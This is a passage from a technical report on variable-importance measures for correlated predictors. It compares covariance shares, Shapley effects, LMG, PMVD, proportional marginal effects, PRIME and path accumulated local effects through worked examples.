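### Why people want shares of a whole

Dividing scores that sum to the variance by the variance turns them into percentages, and most readers feel they understand the statement that temperature accounts for 40% of the variation in bike rentals. People also interpret Sobol' indices as proportions of explained variance. *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs* (2017) attributes this to the fact that the indices of all the sets of predictors add up to one when the predictors are independent.

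A fixed sum also connects the scores to $R^2$, which many analysts already report. Redell (2019), in *Shapley Decomposition of R-Squared in Machine Learning Models*, proposes scores that lie between 0 and 1 and add up to the model's $R^2$. If a model explains 80% of the variance, the scores divide that 80% among the predictors. When $f$ equals the population regression, $R^2$ is $\text{Var}[f(X)]/\text{Var}(Y)$, so scores that sum to $R^2$ are scores that sum to $\text{Var}[f(X)]$, each divided by $\text{Var}(Y)$.

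The property also follows from Shapley's efficiency axiom if a set's value is the variance it explains. The axiom requires the players' values to add up to what all of them achieve together. *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs* (Owen and Prieur, 2016) lists efficiency among "four very compelling properties" that an attribution method should have.

But Shapley values don't guarantee the sum-to-variance property, because the axiom applies to whichever value function the analyst chooses. For $x_1 + x_2$ with marginal sampling, the local Shapley values are $x_1$ and $x_2$. They sum to the prediction in every case, but their mean squares sum to 2 at any correlation. Zhu and Apley point out that neither permutation importance nor the most popular Shapley-based scores sum to the variance.

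### Why additive recovery rules out the sum

Let $f(x) = \beta_1x_1 + \beta_2x_2$, where the predictors are standard normal with correlation $\rho$, and suppose that each score depends only on the predictor's own term. Changing $\rho$ does not change the distribution of either term, so it can't change the sum of the scores. But it does change

$$\text{Var}[f(X)] = \beta_1^2 + \beta_2^2 + 2\rho\beta_1\beta_2,$$

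unless one of the coefficients is zero. The sum of the scores can therefore equal the variance at one correlation at most. If each score is the variance of the predictor's own term, the sum is $\beta_1^2 + \beta_2^2$ and the two agree only at $\rho = 0$.

With $\beta_1 = \beta_2 = 1$ and $\rho = -0.9$, the variance is $1 + 1 - 1.8 = 0.2$, while the recovered scores sum to 2. The conflict also arises for nonlinear additive functions, because their variance includes twice the covariance between each pair of terms, and neither term determines that covariance by itself.

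A rule whose scores sum to the variance and that treats the two predictors alike must give each of them 0.1. If we add a third term, $0.5x_3$, where $X_3$ is independent of the others and has variance 1, its share is 0.25, so $X_3$ ranks above both of the other predictors even though their coefficients are twice as large. Zhu and Apley consider this especially harmful when someone could later break the correlation, since scores near zero would make it seem that neither $X_1$ nor $X_2$ influences the output.

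The low scores are accurate for the first two terms as a pair, since these nearly cancel in the training data. But a variable's share of the variance is not the amount by which the variance would fall if that variable were held fixed. In $x_1 + x_2$ at $\rho = -0.9$, the share of $X_1$ is 0.1, half of the variance, yet holding $X_1$ at its mean while $X_2$ varies as before raises the variance from 0.2 to 1. Learning the value of $X_1$ without controlling it reduces the variance by 0.01 if $X_2$ is unknown and by 0.19 if $X_2$ is known, and the share of 0.1 is the average of these two numbers.

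### Covariance shares

The terms $\beta_1^2$ and $\beta_2^2$ each belong to one predictor. *Decomposition of Explained Variation in the Linear Mixed Model* (2022) calls terms like these direct contributions, and calls covariance terms like $2\rho\beta_1\beta_2$ joint contributions. Most of the dispute is about how to divide the joint contributions.

The simplest rule gives half to each predictor. The score of $X_1$ is then the covariance of its term with the output:

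$$\text{Cov}[\beta_1X_1, f(X)] = \beta_1^2 + \rho\beta_1\beta_2.$$

In linear regression this is the Hoffman–Pratt measure, which Hoffman proposed and Pratt later defended with axioms. Analysts usually compute it as the standardized coefficient times the predictor's correlation with the outcome. The scores still sum to the variance and an absent predictor still gets zero, but a score can be negative, as with the indices of Chastaing and colleagues. With $\beta_1 = 1$, $\beta_2 = 0.5$ and $\rho = -0.9$, $X_2$ scores $0.25 - 0.45 = -0.2$ and $X_1$ scores 0.55, for a total of 0.35.

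The negative number has a meaning. Owen and Prieur note that covariance shares are the Shapley values of a game in which a set's value is the variance of the sum of its terms. The term $0.5x_2$ has a variance of 0.25 on its own, but adding it to $x_1$ lowers the variance from 1 to 0.35, a change of $-0.65$. Its share is the average of 0.25 and $-0.65$, which is $-0.2$. *Decomposition of Explained Variation in the Linear Mixed Model* defends negative shares because a variable can reduce the variance through a strong negative correlation with another.

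Owen and Prieur object, however, that a predictor the function ignores would score zero and so rank above one that the function uses but whose share is negative. A predictor in use can also have a share of zero, as $X_2$ does here if $\rho = -0.5$. Grömping (2015), in *Variable importance in regression models*, rejects the measure and reports that even its current advocates treat negative shares as abnormal and want to find their cause before drawing conclusions.

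Reporting the direct and joint contributions separately (here 1, 0.25 and $-0.9$) keeps additive recovery, but the reader no longer gets one number per predictor. With 12 predictors, there are 66 joint contributions.

### Shapley effects and LMG

Owen proposed Shapley effects in 2014 for independent predictors, and Song, Nelson and Staum recommended them for dependent ones in 2016. For two linear predictors, the Shapley effect of $X_1$ is

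$$\phi_1 = \beta_1^2 + \rho\beta_1\beta_2 - \tfrac12\rho^2(\beta_1^2 - \beta_2^2).$$

The first two terms are the covariance share. The third moves some variance from the predictor with the larger coefficient to the other. In the example with $\beta_2 = 0.5$, it moves 0.304, which changes the shares from 0.55 and $-0.2$ to 0.246 and 0.104.

Shapley effects are never negative, because knowing one more predictor cannot reduce the variance explained. Owen and Prieur also value Shapley effects because they exist for any joint distribution, even when some combinations of predictor values are impossible. In one of their examples, the output is a sea turtle's weight, and the predictors are whether it is male and whether it is carrying eggs. They acknowledge that comparing the importance of these predictors may seem unreasonable, but the Shapley effects are still well defined.

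The main drawback of Shapley effects is that they assign importance to proxies. For the function $x_1$, for example, $X_2$ gets $\rho^2/2$. Mase and colleagues, however, consider it desirable that a score can assign importance to a variable the model does not use, because they want to measure the importance of race in the predictions of a recidivism algorithm trained without it.

Owen and Prieur defend equal credit with an extreme example, $f(x) = 10^6x_1 + x_2$, where $x_1$ always equals $10^6x_2$. The first predictor has by far the larger coefficient and variance, but both get the same Shapley effect. They find this reasonable because $f$ can be written as a function of either predictor alone. Their argument is convincing when the dependence is exact. But if $f(x) = x_1$ and the correlation is 0.9, $f$ is not a function of $x_2$, and the proxy $x_2$ still gets about two fifths of the variance.

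Regression analysts had the same method decades earlier. Lindeman, Merenda and Gold described it in 1980, and it now goes by their initials, LMG. Adding predictors to a regression one at a time divides $R^2$ among them, but the result depends on the order. For $x_1 + 0.5x_2$ at $\rho = -0.9$, $X_2$ explains 0.16 of the variance if it enters first and 0.0475 if it enters second. LMG averages over all orders, which gives the same 0.104 as before. (Dividing by the variance of $Y$ turns these amounts into shares of $R^2$.)

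### Grömping's criteria and PMVD

Grömping lists twelve criteria that statisticians have proposed for relative importance in linear regression. Four of them separate the main methods:

- **Proper decomposition:** the shares add up to the explained variance.
- **Non-negativity:** no share is negative.
- **Exclusion:** a predictor with a coefficient of zero gets zero.
- **Inclusion:** a predictor with a nonzero coefficient gets a nonzero share.

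The twelve properties do not include additive recovery. The closest is orthogonal compatibility, which requires that if a group of predictors is uncorrelated with the rest, their shares add up to the group's own variance. The last column of the table shows additive recovery for comparison.

| Score | Proper decomposition | Non-negativity | Exclusion | Inclusion | Additive recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
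| Variance of the own term, $\beta_j^2\,\text{Var}(X_j)$ | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Hoffman–Pratt | yes | no | yes | no | no |
| LMG | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| PMVD | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |

Barry Feldman designed PMVD (proportional marginal variance decomposition) in 2005 to satisfy exclusion. Like LMG, it averages each predictor's contribution over all orders of entry, but it gives more weight to orders in which the predictors that enter early explain a lot. Grömping knows of no other method that satisfies both non-negativity and exclusion. Feldman's *A Theory of Attribution* (2007) treats the division of joint effects more generally.

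Grömping nevertheless doubts that exclusion is reasonable when the causal structure is unknown, because a predictor may act indirectly. On this view, LMG suits questions about causes, and PMVD suits questions about what a predictor adds to the others. In data on fertility in 182 Swiss provinces, both methods rank education first among five predictors. PMVD gives education a much larger share than army examination results, while LMG moves part of that share to the examination results. The data cannot settle which division is right, and Grömping concludes that all such metrics still lack a convincing theoretical basis.

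### Proportional marginal effects

Herin, Il Idrissi and colleagues (2022), in *Proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis*, extend Feldman's idea from linear regression to any function. Let $w(A)$ be the variance that remains when one knows every predictor except those in the set $A$, which is the total index of the group. For two predictors, write $w_1$ and $w_2$ for the values of $w$ for each one alone, and $V$ for the variance of the output. Each predictor first receives its own $w_j$. The two then divide the rest in proportion to those amounts:

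$$\text{PME}_1 = w_1 + \frac{w_1}{w_1 + w_2}(V - w_1 - w_2) = \frac{w_1}{w_1 + w_2}\,V.$$

The Shapley effect would divide the rest equally. If $X_2$ is absent, then $w_2 = 0$ and its proportional marginal effect (PME) is zero, even if it is a close proxy for $X_1$. The PME is zero because it uses the variance lost without a predictor rather than the variance the predictor explains alone. For $f(x) = x_1$ at $\rho = 0.9$, $X_1$ alone explains 1 and $X_2$ alone explains 0.81, so dividing the variance in proportion to those numbers would give $X_2$ a share of $0.81/1.81$, or 45%.

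With more predictors, we can remove them one at a time and assign each the variance lost when it is removed. A predictor's PME is the weighted average of its loss over all orders of removal. Shapley effects weight the orders equally, whereas PME weights each order by one divided by the product of the total losses after each step. Orders that remove the least useful predictors first therefore get the most weight.

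The earlier function $x_1 + x_2 + 0.001x_3$, where $X_1$ and $X_3$ have correlation 0.9 and $X_2$ is independent of both, has variance 2.0018. $X_2$ gets exactly 1 under either method, which leaves 1.0018 for $X_1$ and $X_3$.

- If $X_3$ goes before $X_1$, the loss is only $0.001^2 \times 0.19$, or $1.9 \times 10^{-7}$.
- If $X_3$ goes after $X_1$, the loss is $1.0018 - 0.19 = 0.8118$, because $X_3$ was standing in for $X_1$.

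The Shapley effect gives the two orders equal weight, so the average loss is 0.4059, or 0.2028 of the variance. Under PME, the weights of the two orders are in the ratio $w_3 : w_1$, so the order in which $X_3$ goes last has a weight of about one in a million. The average loss is then about $10^{-6}$, or $5.0 \times 10^{-7}$ of the variance. Cho and Joseph use this example to show that PME also gives small scores to predictors that are nearly absent.

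PME still lacks additive recovery. Herin and colleagues derive the scores for $x_1 + \beta x_2 + x_3$, where $X_2$ and $X_3$ have correlation $\rho$ and $X_1$ is independent of them. In units of variance, the score of $X_3$ is

$$\frac{1 + \beta^2 + 2\rho\beta}{1 + \beta^2} = 1 + \frac{2\rho\beta}{1 + \beta^2}.$$

The term $x_3$ always has a variance of 1, but with $\beta = 1$, its score is 0.1 at $\rho = -0.9$ and 1.9 at $\rho = 0.9$. If $\beta$ rises to 2, the score at $\rho = 0.9$ falls to 1.72.

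The next table compares the three allocations with the variance of each predictor's own term. Each cell gives the scores of $X_1$ and $X_2$ at $\rho = -0.9$.

| Score | $x_1 + x_2$ | $x_1 + 0.5x_2$ | $x_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of the own term | 1, 1 | 1, 0.25 | 1, 0 |
| Covariance share | 0.1, 0.1 | 0.55, −0.2 | 1, 0 |
| Shapley effect | 0.1, 0.1 | 0.246, 0.104 | 0.595, 0.405 |
| PME | 0.1, 0.1 | 0.28, 0.07 | 1, 0 |
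| Variance of the output | 0.2 | 0.35 | 1 |

For two linear predictors, the ratio of their PME scores is $\beta_1^2 : \beta_2^2$ at every correlation, so PME recovers their relative importance but not their absolute importance. The ratio of either score to that of an independent third predictor still changes with the correlation, as it did for $0.5x_3$.

Herin and colleagues consider PME's clearer rankings an advantage. In $x_1 + 10x_2 + x_3$, as the correlation between $X_2$ and $X_3$ approaches 1, the Shapley effects give each of them about half of the variance, whereas PME gives 98% to $X_2$. *The Importance of Variable Importance* (2022) describes the same contrast in regression, where LMG approaches equal shares and PMVD's shares depend on the data. The clearer ranking may be no more accurate, because the separate coefficients of nearly identical predictors are hard to estimate. At a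 correlation of exactly 1, the rule for zero values of $w$ treats the two predictors alike, and the PME of $X_2$ drops from 98% to just under 50%.

Herin and colleagues recommend reading PME and Shapley effects together. For $f(x) = x_1 + x_2$ with a third predictor $X_3$ correlated with $X_1$ at 0.9, the Shapley effects are 30%, 50% and 20%, and the PMEs are 50%, 50% and zero. Together they show that $X_3$ is informative about the output but that $f$ does not use it.

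### Screening with PRIME

The zero score is guaranteed only for exact values of $w$. Herin and colleagues' robot-arm example shows how much estimation can matter. The arm has four segments, and the output is the distance from the shoulder to the far end. The inputs are the four segment lengths and four strongly correlated angles. Rotating the whole arm at the shoulder leaves the distance unchanged, so the output doesn't depend on the shoulder angle, and that angle's true PME is zero. From 2,000 simulated cases, Herin and colleagues estimate it at 4.9%, higher than the estimates for two of the four lengths. They find it reassuring that no input scores zero, since all eight appear in the formula.

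Cho and Joseph's own method, proportional inclusive marginal effects (PRIME), addresses this problem by deciding first which predictors matter:

1. A ridge regression, which shrinks all the coefficients toward zero, ranks the predictors. A standard criterion that penalizes larger models decides how many of the top ones to start with.
2. A forward search adds the predictor that most increases the estimated explained variance, as long as the gain exceeds a margin for sampling error. For a fifth predictor, the margin is about 1.8 times the estimated standard error of the gain.
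3. A backward search removes predictors whose loss would not exceed such a margin, and recomputes the losses after each removal.
4. The remaining predictors get their estimated PMEs, and all the others get exactly zero.

If five of 100 predictors remain, the last step needs 32 subsets instead of about $10^{30}$. Cho and Joseph also prove that, in the population, an unnecessary predictor has a PME of zero and keeping it doesn't change the other scores.

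PRIME also has to separate signal from noise in the outcome. A common estimator counts the spread of outcomes among similar cases as noise, but part of that spread arises because the regression function changes from case to case. PRIME removes most of this change by fitting a small linear regression to each group of neighbors. If the regression function has the form $u + u^2$ near a case and the neighbors are spread evenly within 0.3 of it, the common estimator counts 0.031 of signal variance as noise. The local regression reduces this to 0.0007.

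The guarantee for the forward search assumes that while any predictors that matter are still missing, adding at least one of them alone would improve the predictions. The product $x_1x_2$ with independent standard normal predictors violates this assumption. Neither predictor helps without the other, and both have linear coefficients of zero, so the search could easily stop before finding either. PRIME would then give scores of zero to the only two predictors the function uses. Even when screening works perfectly, PRIME estimates the same quantity as PME and so depends on correlation in the same way.

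### Should the scores have to sum to anything?

Verdinelli and Wasserman see no clear reason to expect importance to be additive, particularly when predictors interact. For the product $x_1x_2$ with independent standard normal predictors, the total indices sum to twice the variance. The Shapley effects are $\tfrac12$ each, so they sum to the variance, but they understate what an analyst would lose by dropping either predictor.

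They also ask why the Shapley axioms should refer to every submodel, since most submodels predict poorly. With 20 predictors, the Shapley effect of each one averages over 524,288 subsets of the others, few of which anyone would use as a model. Grömping's review describes a possible reply from Budescu, and later Johnson and LeBreton, who argued that a good metric should reflect what a predictor contributes alone, what it adds to all the others, and what it adds to the subsets in between. This argument supports considering several submodels, but it doesn't justify making the scores sum to the variance. An analyst could report just what each predictor contributes alone and what it adds to all the others.

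Verdinelli and Wasserman also doubt that a predictor with ten times the Shapley value of another is ten times as important. They ask what a value of 7.2 means, and a defender of Shapley values can answer that it is 10% of the variance when the variance is 72. But the engineer still can't tell from that percentage how changing the predictor would affect the output.

The case for a fixed sum is much stronger when there is a real total to divide. Mase and colleagues mention analysts who tell advertisers what percentage of sales to attribute to each channel, and others who attribute a profit or loss to its sources. Shares that added up to ten times the sales would be useless to the advertiser. Someone explaining a fitted function rarely has to divide its variance. Zhu and Apley usually prefer additive recovery, but they accept that the choice could depend on the application.

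An analyst who only wants percentages can divide each recovered score by their sum. For $x_1 + x_2$, each predictor gets 50%, whatever the correlation between them. The percentages are shares of the total importance rather than of the variance, and each one depends on the other predictors' terms, so the analyst should report the original scores as well.

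## A measure built to have all three properties

Marginal sampling gives scores with all three properties, but only by evaluating $f$ far from the data. Zhu and Apley designed a measure called path accumulated local effects to have the same properties while using only predictor combinations close to real cases.

### Linking differences into paths

An accumulated local effects (ALE) curve averages the changes in $f$ within narrow intervals of $X_j$ and then adds up the averages. The path version adds up the individual changes without averaging them first. With $n$ cases, the computation has six steps:

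1. Cut the range of $X_j$ into $K$ intervals with about $n/K$ cases each.
2. For each case, take the difference in $f$ across its interval, as for an ALE curve.
3. Link one difference from each interval into a path. This gives $n/K$ paths and uses every difference once.
4. Add up the differences along each path from left to right. Each path is now a function of $x_j$.
5. Center the path functions by shifting each one so that it is zero at a common point $c$.
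6. Take the variance of the values over both the paths and the distribution of $X_j$. This is the total effect.

Averaging the differences in each interval first gives the ALE curve instead, whose variance is the main effect. *A machine learning approach to volatility forecasting* (2026) uses a score of this kind, dividing the standard deviation of each predictor's curve by the sum of these standard deviations over all predictors.

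For a small example, take $f(x) = x_1 + x_2 + 2(x_1 - 0.5)(x_2 - 0.5)$ and two intervals for $x_1$, from 0 to 0.5 and from 0.5 to 1. Suppose each interval has three cases, with $x_2$ equal to 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. The slope of $f$ in $x_1$ is $2x_2$ and each interval has length 0.5, so the difference for each case is simply its $x_2$. Linking cases with the same $x_2$ and centering at 0.5 gives these functions:

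| Path | $x_1 = 0$ | $x_1 = 0.5$ | $x_1 = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_2 = 0.1$ | −0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| $x_2 = 0.5$ | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| $x_2 = 0.9$ | −0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Averaged first | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

The paths fan out because of the interaction. The total effect includes this spread, and the main effect does not.

In real data, the cases in neighboring intervals rarely match so neatly, so step 3 needs a rule. The quantile version links differences by size. The smallest difference in every interval goes into the first path, the second smallest into the second path, and so on. With unlimited data and very narrow intervals, the path at level $u$ follows $q_u(z)$, the $u$-quantile of the slope of $f$ in $x_j$ among cases with $X_j = z$. The path function and the total effect are then

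$$g(x, u) = \int_c^x q_u(z)\,dz, \qquad \text{total}_j = \text{Var}[g(X_j, U)],$$

where $U$ is uniform between 0 and 1 and independent of $X_j$.

Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, propose two scores that square the same differences without first adding them up. The first is half the average squared difference. For the function above, with uniform predictors and $K$ equal intervals, it is $2/(3K^2)$, or 0.0067 with ten intervals and 0.000067 with a hundred. They acknowledge that their scores are sensitive to the grid. The second score divides each difference by the length of its interval, averages the squares and multiplies by the variance of $X_j$. This keeps the score from shrinking as the grid gets finer, but for $f(x) = x_1^2$ with a standard normal predictor it approaches 4 (before division by the output variance),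 whereas additive recovery in its variance form requires 2. Adding up the differences before squaring them avoids both problems.

### Why the three properties hold

Let $\omega$ stand for a randomly chosen path and $g(x, \omega)$ for its centered function. The law of total variance splits the total effect into two parts:

$$\text{total}_j = \text{Var}\big[E[g(X_j, \omega) \mid X_j]\big] + E\big[\text{Var}[g(X_j, \omega) \mid X_j]\big].$$

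The first part is the variance of the average path. At any value $x$, the average path is an average of integrals, and the order of averaging and integrating can be swapped:

$$E[g(x, \omega)] = \int_c^x E\left[\frac{\partial f(X)}{\partial x_j} \,\Big|\, X_j = z\right] dz = \text{ALE}_j(x) + \text{constant}.$$

This requires that wherever the paths cross $x_j = z$, the other predictors' values have their real distribution among cases with $X_j = z$. Using each case in an interval exactly once ensures this. In the quantile version, the average of all the quantiles of a variable is its mean, which leads to the same result. Hence

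$$\text{total}_j = \text{main}_j + E\big[\text{Var}[g(X_j, \omega) \mid X_j]\big].$$

The second part is the average spread between paths at the same value of $x_j$. The three properties follow from this equation:

- **Zero for absent predictors.** If $f$ does not use $x_j$, every difference is zero, so all paths are flat and both scores are zero.
- **Additive recovery.** If $f(x) = f_j(x_j) + f_{-j}(x_{-j})$, the second term cancels from every difference. Every path is then $f_j(x) - f_j(c)$, and both scores equal $\text{Var}[f_j(X_j)]$.
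- **Comparable main and total effects.** The spread can't be negative, so the total is at least the main effect. The two are equal only if all the paths coincide, which means that the slope in $x_j$ does not depend on the other predictors. Zhu and Apley conclude that $f$ is then additive in $X_j$.

The proof holds for any centering point and any reasonable way of linking the differences, so the three properties don't determine either choice, though both affect the size of the total.

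### The centering point

Zhu and Apley plot the paths for the function above but do not derive its total effect. The values here and in the later examples are unpublished calculations made for this report from their definitions.

With both predictors independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the slope in $x_1$ is $2x_2$, and its $u$-quantile is $2u$. The path functions are therefore $g(x, u) = 2u(x - c)$, and

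$$\text{total}_1 = 4\,\text{Var}[U(X_1 - c)] = \frac19 + \frac{(c - 0.5)^2}{3}.$$

| Center | Main effect | Spread between paths | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| $c = 0.5$ | 0.083 | 0.028 | 0.111 |
| $c = 0.25$ | 0.083 | 0.049 | 0.132 |
| $c = 0$ | 0.083 | 0.111 | 0.194 |

At 0.5 the total is 1/9, the same as the total Sobol' index. At 0 the spread is four times as large, although the function and the data are the same. Multiplying out the function gives $f(x) = 2x_1x_2 + 0.5$. When $x_1 = 0$, the output is 0.5 whatever $x_2$ is, so a path that starts from zero there is $f$ minus 0.5. Its variance is therefore the entire output variance, 7/36, including the part from the main effect of $X_2$.

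Zhu and Apley choose the $c$ that gives the smallest total, and note that it is usually close to the mean of $X_j$. This makes sense because another use of the law of total variance, this time conditioning on the path, gives

$$\text{total}_j = E\big[\text{Var}[g(X_j, \omega) \mid \omega]\big] + \text{Var}\big[E[g(X_j, \omega) \mid \omega]\big].$$

The first part is the average variance along a path, which does not depend on $c$. The second is the variance of the paths' means, and the best $c$ is the single common point that minimizes it.

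Subtracting each path's own mean would be simpler and would remove the second part completely. Heiß, Bögel and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation*, center the curves that show how each case's prediction changes with one predictor in this way. After centering, the spread between those curves comes only from interactions. The proof of the three properties still holds, because centering changes the average path only by a constant.

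The difference can be noticeable when a predictor takes part in several interactions. Let $f(x) = x_1x_2 + x_1^2x_3$ with independent standard normal predictors, and let each path keep $x_2$ and $x_3$ fixed. Centering each path on its own mean gives 3, which is the total Sobol' index of $X_1$. Centering every path at the same point $x_1 = c$ gives 3.75 for the best choice of $c$, and 4 when $c$ is the mean of $X_1$. No single $c$ is best for both interactions, because the best value is $c = 0$ for the first and $c = \pm1$ for the second.

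### A product of correlated predictors

Let $f(x) = x_1x_2$, where the predictors are standard normal with correlation $\rho$. The slope in $x_1$ is $x_2$. Among cases with $X_1 = z$, it is normal with mean $\rho z$ and variance $1 - \rho^2$, so its $u$-quantile is $\rho z + \sqrt{1 - \rho^2}\,q_u$, where $q_u$ is the $u$-quantile of a standard normal variable. Integrating from $c = 0$ gives

$$g(x, u) = \tfrac12\rho x^2 + \sqrt{1 - \rho^2}\,q_u\,x.$$

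The two terms are uncorrelated and have variances $\rho^2/2$ and $1 - \rho^2$. The first is the main effect, the second is the spread between paths, and together they make

$$\text{total}_1 = 1 - \frac{\rho^2}{2}.$$

Any other center would add $(1 - \rho^2)c^2$, so zero is the best choice.

| Correlation | Main effect | Spread between paths | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.75 | 0.875 |
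| 0.9 | 0.405 | 0.19 | 0.595 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

The order is right at every correlation, unlike with the classical indices. The scores change with the correlation, so the measure fails Verdinelli and Wasserman's correlation-free axiom even though it has additive recovery. At $\rho = 0.9$, interaction makes up about a third of the total. Other methods split the same product very differently, so an analyst can't compare gaps from different methods.

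### Noise and the connected version

Zhu and Apley demonstrate a weakness of the quantile version with $f(x) = x_1 + x_2 + \text{noise}$. The noise represents the small, rapid fluctuations that training leaves in a model, especially in forests and boosted trees, whose predictions jump at every split. The differences in an interval would all be equal if not for the noise, so sorting them by size sorts them by their errors. The most negative errors all go into one path and the most positive into another, where they accumulate instead of canceling.

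Suppose the predictors are uniform, there are 100 equal intervals with many cases in each, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.01. The main effect of $X_1$ is still about 0.083. Each difference has an error variance of $2 \times 0.01^2$, and the errors within a path have the same sign, so the spread is about $0.01^2 \times 100^2/6 = 0.167$. Noise that barely changes any prediction therefore raises the total to 0.25, three times the correct value. Doubling the number of intervals would quadruple the spread.

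If the paths instead link cases with similar values of $x_2$, the errors along a path are independent and mostly cancel. The spread falls to $0.01^2 \times 100/2 = 0.005$, or 6% of the main effect.

Zhu and Apley grant that a noisy $f$ technically contains an interaction, but consider the inflated score undesirable. This partly conflicts with their aim of explaining the fitted function, good or bad. Still, most users would surely prefer a score that ignores fluctuations of this size.

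Sorting by size can also fail when $f$ is smooth. For $f(x) = x_1^2x_2$ with independent standard normal predictors, the slope in $x_1$ is $2x_1x_2$. A case with a large $x_2$ has one of the lowest slopes when $x_1$ is negative and one of the highest when $x_1$ is positive. The quantile version therefore joins cases with high $x_2$ on one side of $x_1 = 0$ to cases with low $x_2$ on the other, and gives a total of 3. Paths that keep $x_2$ fixed give 2, which is the total Sobol' index.

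With only two predictors, the remedy is to sort the cases in each interval by the other predictor. With more, there is no natural order, so the connected version builds one with a tree. At the start, the cases in each of the $K$ intervals form one group. For each of the other predictors, the algorithm splits every interval's group at its own median of that predictor, computes the average difference in the lower and upper halves, and takes the absolute gap between the two averages. It adds up these gaps over all the intervals and splits every group on the predictor with the largest sum. It then repeats the process separately for the set of lower halves and the set of upper halves, until every group contains a single case. The cases that end up in the same position in the tree form a path.

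Zhu and Apley illustrate this with $f(x) = x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + 2x_1x_2$ and 20 cases in four intervals, which gives five paths. The slope in $x_1$ is $1 + 2x_2$, so the first split is on $x_2$, which separates low differences from high ones. In general, the rule tends to split on predictors that interact with $X_j$, so neighboring cases on a path should be similar in the predictors that matter. The rule also handles $x_1^2x_2$, where the gap changes sign at $x_1 = 0$, because it uses absolute gaps.

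The tree can, however, fail to find the predictors that determine the slope. Suppose $f(x) = x_1x_2x_3$, where the predictors are independent and standard normal, and the data include many irrelevant predictors. The slope in $x_1$ is $x_2x_3$, which averages zero in both halves of a split on $x_2$ or on $x_3$. The tree therefore chooses its first split by chance, and it may make several more useless splits before it finds $x_2$ or $x_3$. With 100 paths, it can make only about seven splits in a row. Neighboring cases on a path may then have unrelated slopes, and the total may be well below its correct value of 1. The quantile version handles this function correctly because the order of the slopes is the same at every value of $x_1$.

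### How much depends on the paths

The quantile version links the largest differences with the largest and the smallest with the smallest. This makes the differences along a path as strongly correlated as possible, so no other way of linking gives a larger total.

At the other extreme, an analyst could link differences at random. High and low differences would then cancel along each path, so the paths would all stay close to the average. In the uniform example with $c = 0.5$, the spread would be $1/(12K)$, or 0.0008 with 100 intervals, compared with 0.028 in the quantile version. With enough intervals, the total effect would nearly equal the main effect despite the interaction. Zhu and Apley acknowledge that someone could construct paths whose spread does not grow with the strength of the interaction. They rely on connected paths to prevent this, and note that random linking might violate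 a technical condition of their theorem in the limit.

When $X_j$ is independent of the other predictors, the natural choice is to keep the others fixed along each path. The path function is then $f(x, x_{-j}) - f(c, x_{-j})$, the change in one case's prediction as $x_j$ moves away from $c$. When the predictors are correlated, paths that held the others fixed would leave the region covered by the data, so each path must pass through different cases. With two standard normal predictors and a correlation of 0.9, the median path runs from $(-2, -1.8)$ to $(2, 1.8)$. It accumulates only the changes due to $x_1$, but $x_2$ also varies along the path.

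Like an ALE curve, a path is therefore only a chain of local effects. A large spread shows that local effects differ among similar values of $x_j$, but no path shows what would happen to a real case if $x_j$ moved across its whole range.

### Where equality can fail to mean additivity

The last row of the table for $x_1x_2$ shows a limit of the third property. When $X_1$ always equals $X_2$, all cases with $X_1 = z$ have the same slope, $z$, so all the paths coincide. The main and total effects are then both 0.5, even though the function is a pure product.

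The function $\tfrac12x_1^2 + \tfrac12x_2^2$ is additive and would get the same scores as the product $x_1x_2$. The two functions differ by $\tfrac12(x_1 - x_2)^2$, which is zero on the line $x_1 = x_2$ and has zero slope there, so a method that stays near the data can't distinguish them. The condition "equal only if $f$ is additive" therefore means that $f$ is additive where there are data.

Even that is too generous when the data have gaps. Suppose $X_2$ is a switch. When it is off, $X_1$ takes any value from 0 to 3 and the output is always 0. When it is on, $X_1$ lies either between 0 and 1, where the output is 0, or between 2 and 3, where the output is 1. With the switch on, the function rises from 0 to 1 between $x_1 = 1.2$ and $x_1 = 1.8$, but the data contain no cases with the switch on and $X_1$ in that range.

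With narrow intervals, every difference is zero, so $X_1$ gets a main effect and a total effect of zero. But among real cases, the output depends entirely on $X_1$ when the switch is on and not at all on $X_1$ when it is off. No additive function fits this pattern. The step in the proof from equal slopes to an additive function fails here because it requires data that connect the low and high values of $x_1$ for each setting of the other predictors. Absent predictors are still guaranteed scores of zero, but a predictor that scores zero may not be absent, so an analyst who discards predictors with a total effect of zero could lose one that matters.

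### Categorical predictors

Adding up differences from left to right requires an order, as Grömping notes, and categories such as types of housing have none. Zhu and Apley place categories next to each other when their cases have similar values of the other predictors, to minimize extrapolation. Each pair of neighboring categories then acts as an interval, and the cases in both categories supply the differences. The connected version averages some of the differences if an interval has too many cases for the number of paths, and reuses some if the interval has too few.

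If $f$ is additive in the predictor, the order has no effect on the scores, but otherwise it can change them greatly. Suppose categories A, B and C are equally common, and a second predictor $X_2$ is always 0 in A, always 1 in C, and 0 or 1 equally often in B. Let $f$ equal $x_2$ in B and 0 in A and C.

| Order | Curve at A | Curve at B | Curve at C | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 0.25 | −0.5 | 0.097 |
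| A, C, B | 0 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.125 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.014 |

In the first row, the step from A to B averages $x_2$ over the cases in A and B, which gives 0.25. The step from B to C averages $-x_2$ over the cases in B and C, which gives $-0.75$. The similarity rule would choose this order, since B lies between A and C. But the accumulated effect is then 0.5 lower for C than for A, although $f$ is zero in both. This problem does not arise for a predictor with two categories. The chapter *Accumulated Local Effects (ALE)* recommends using a natural order where one exists.

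### The number of intervals and the cost

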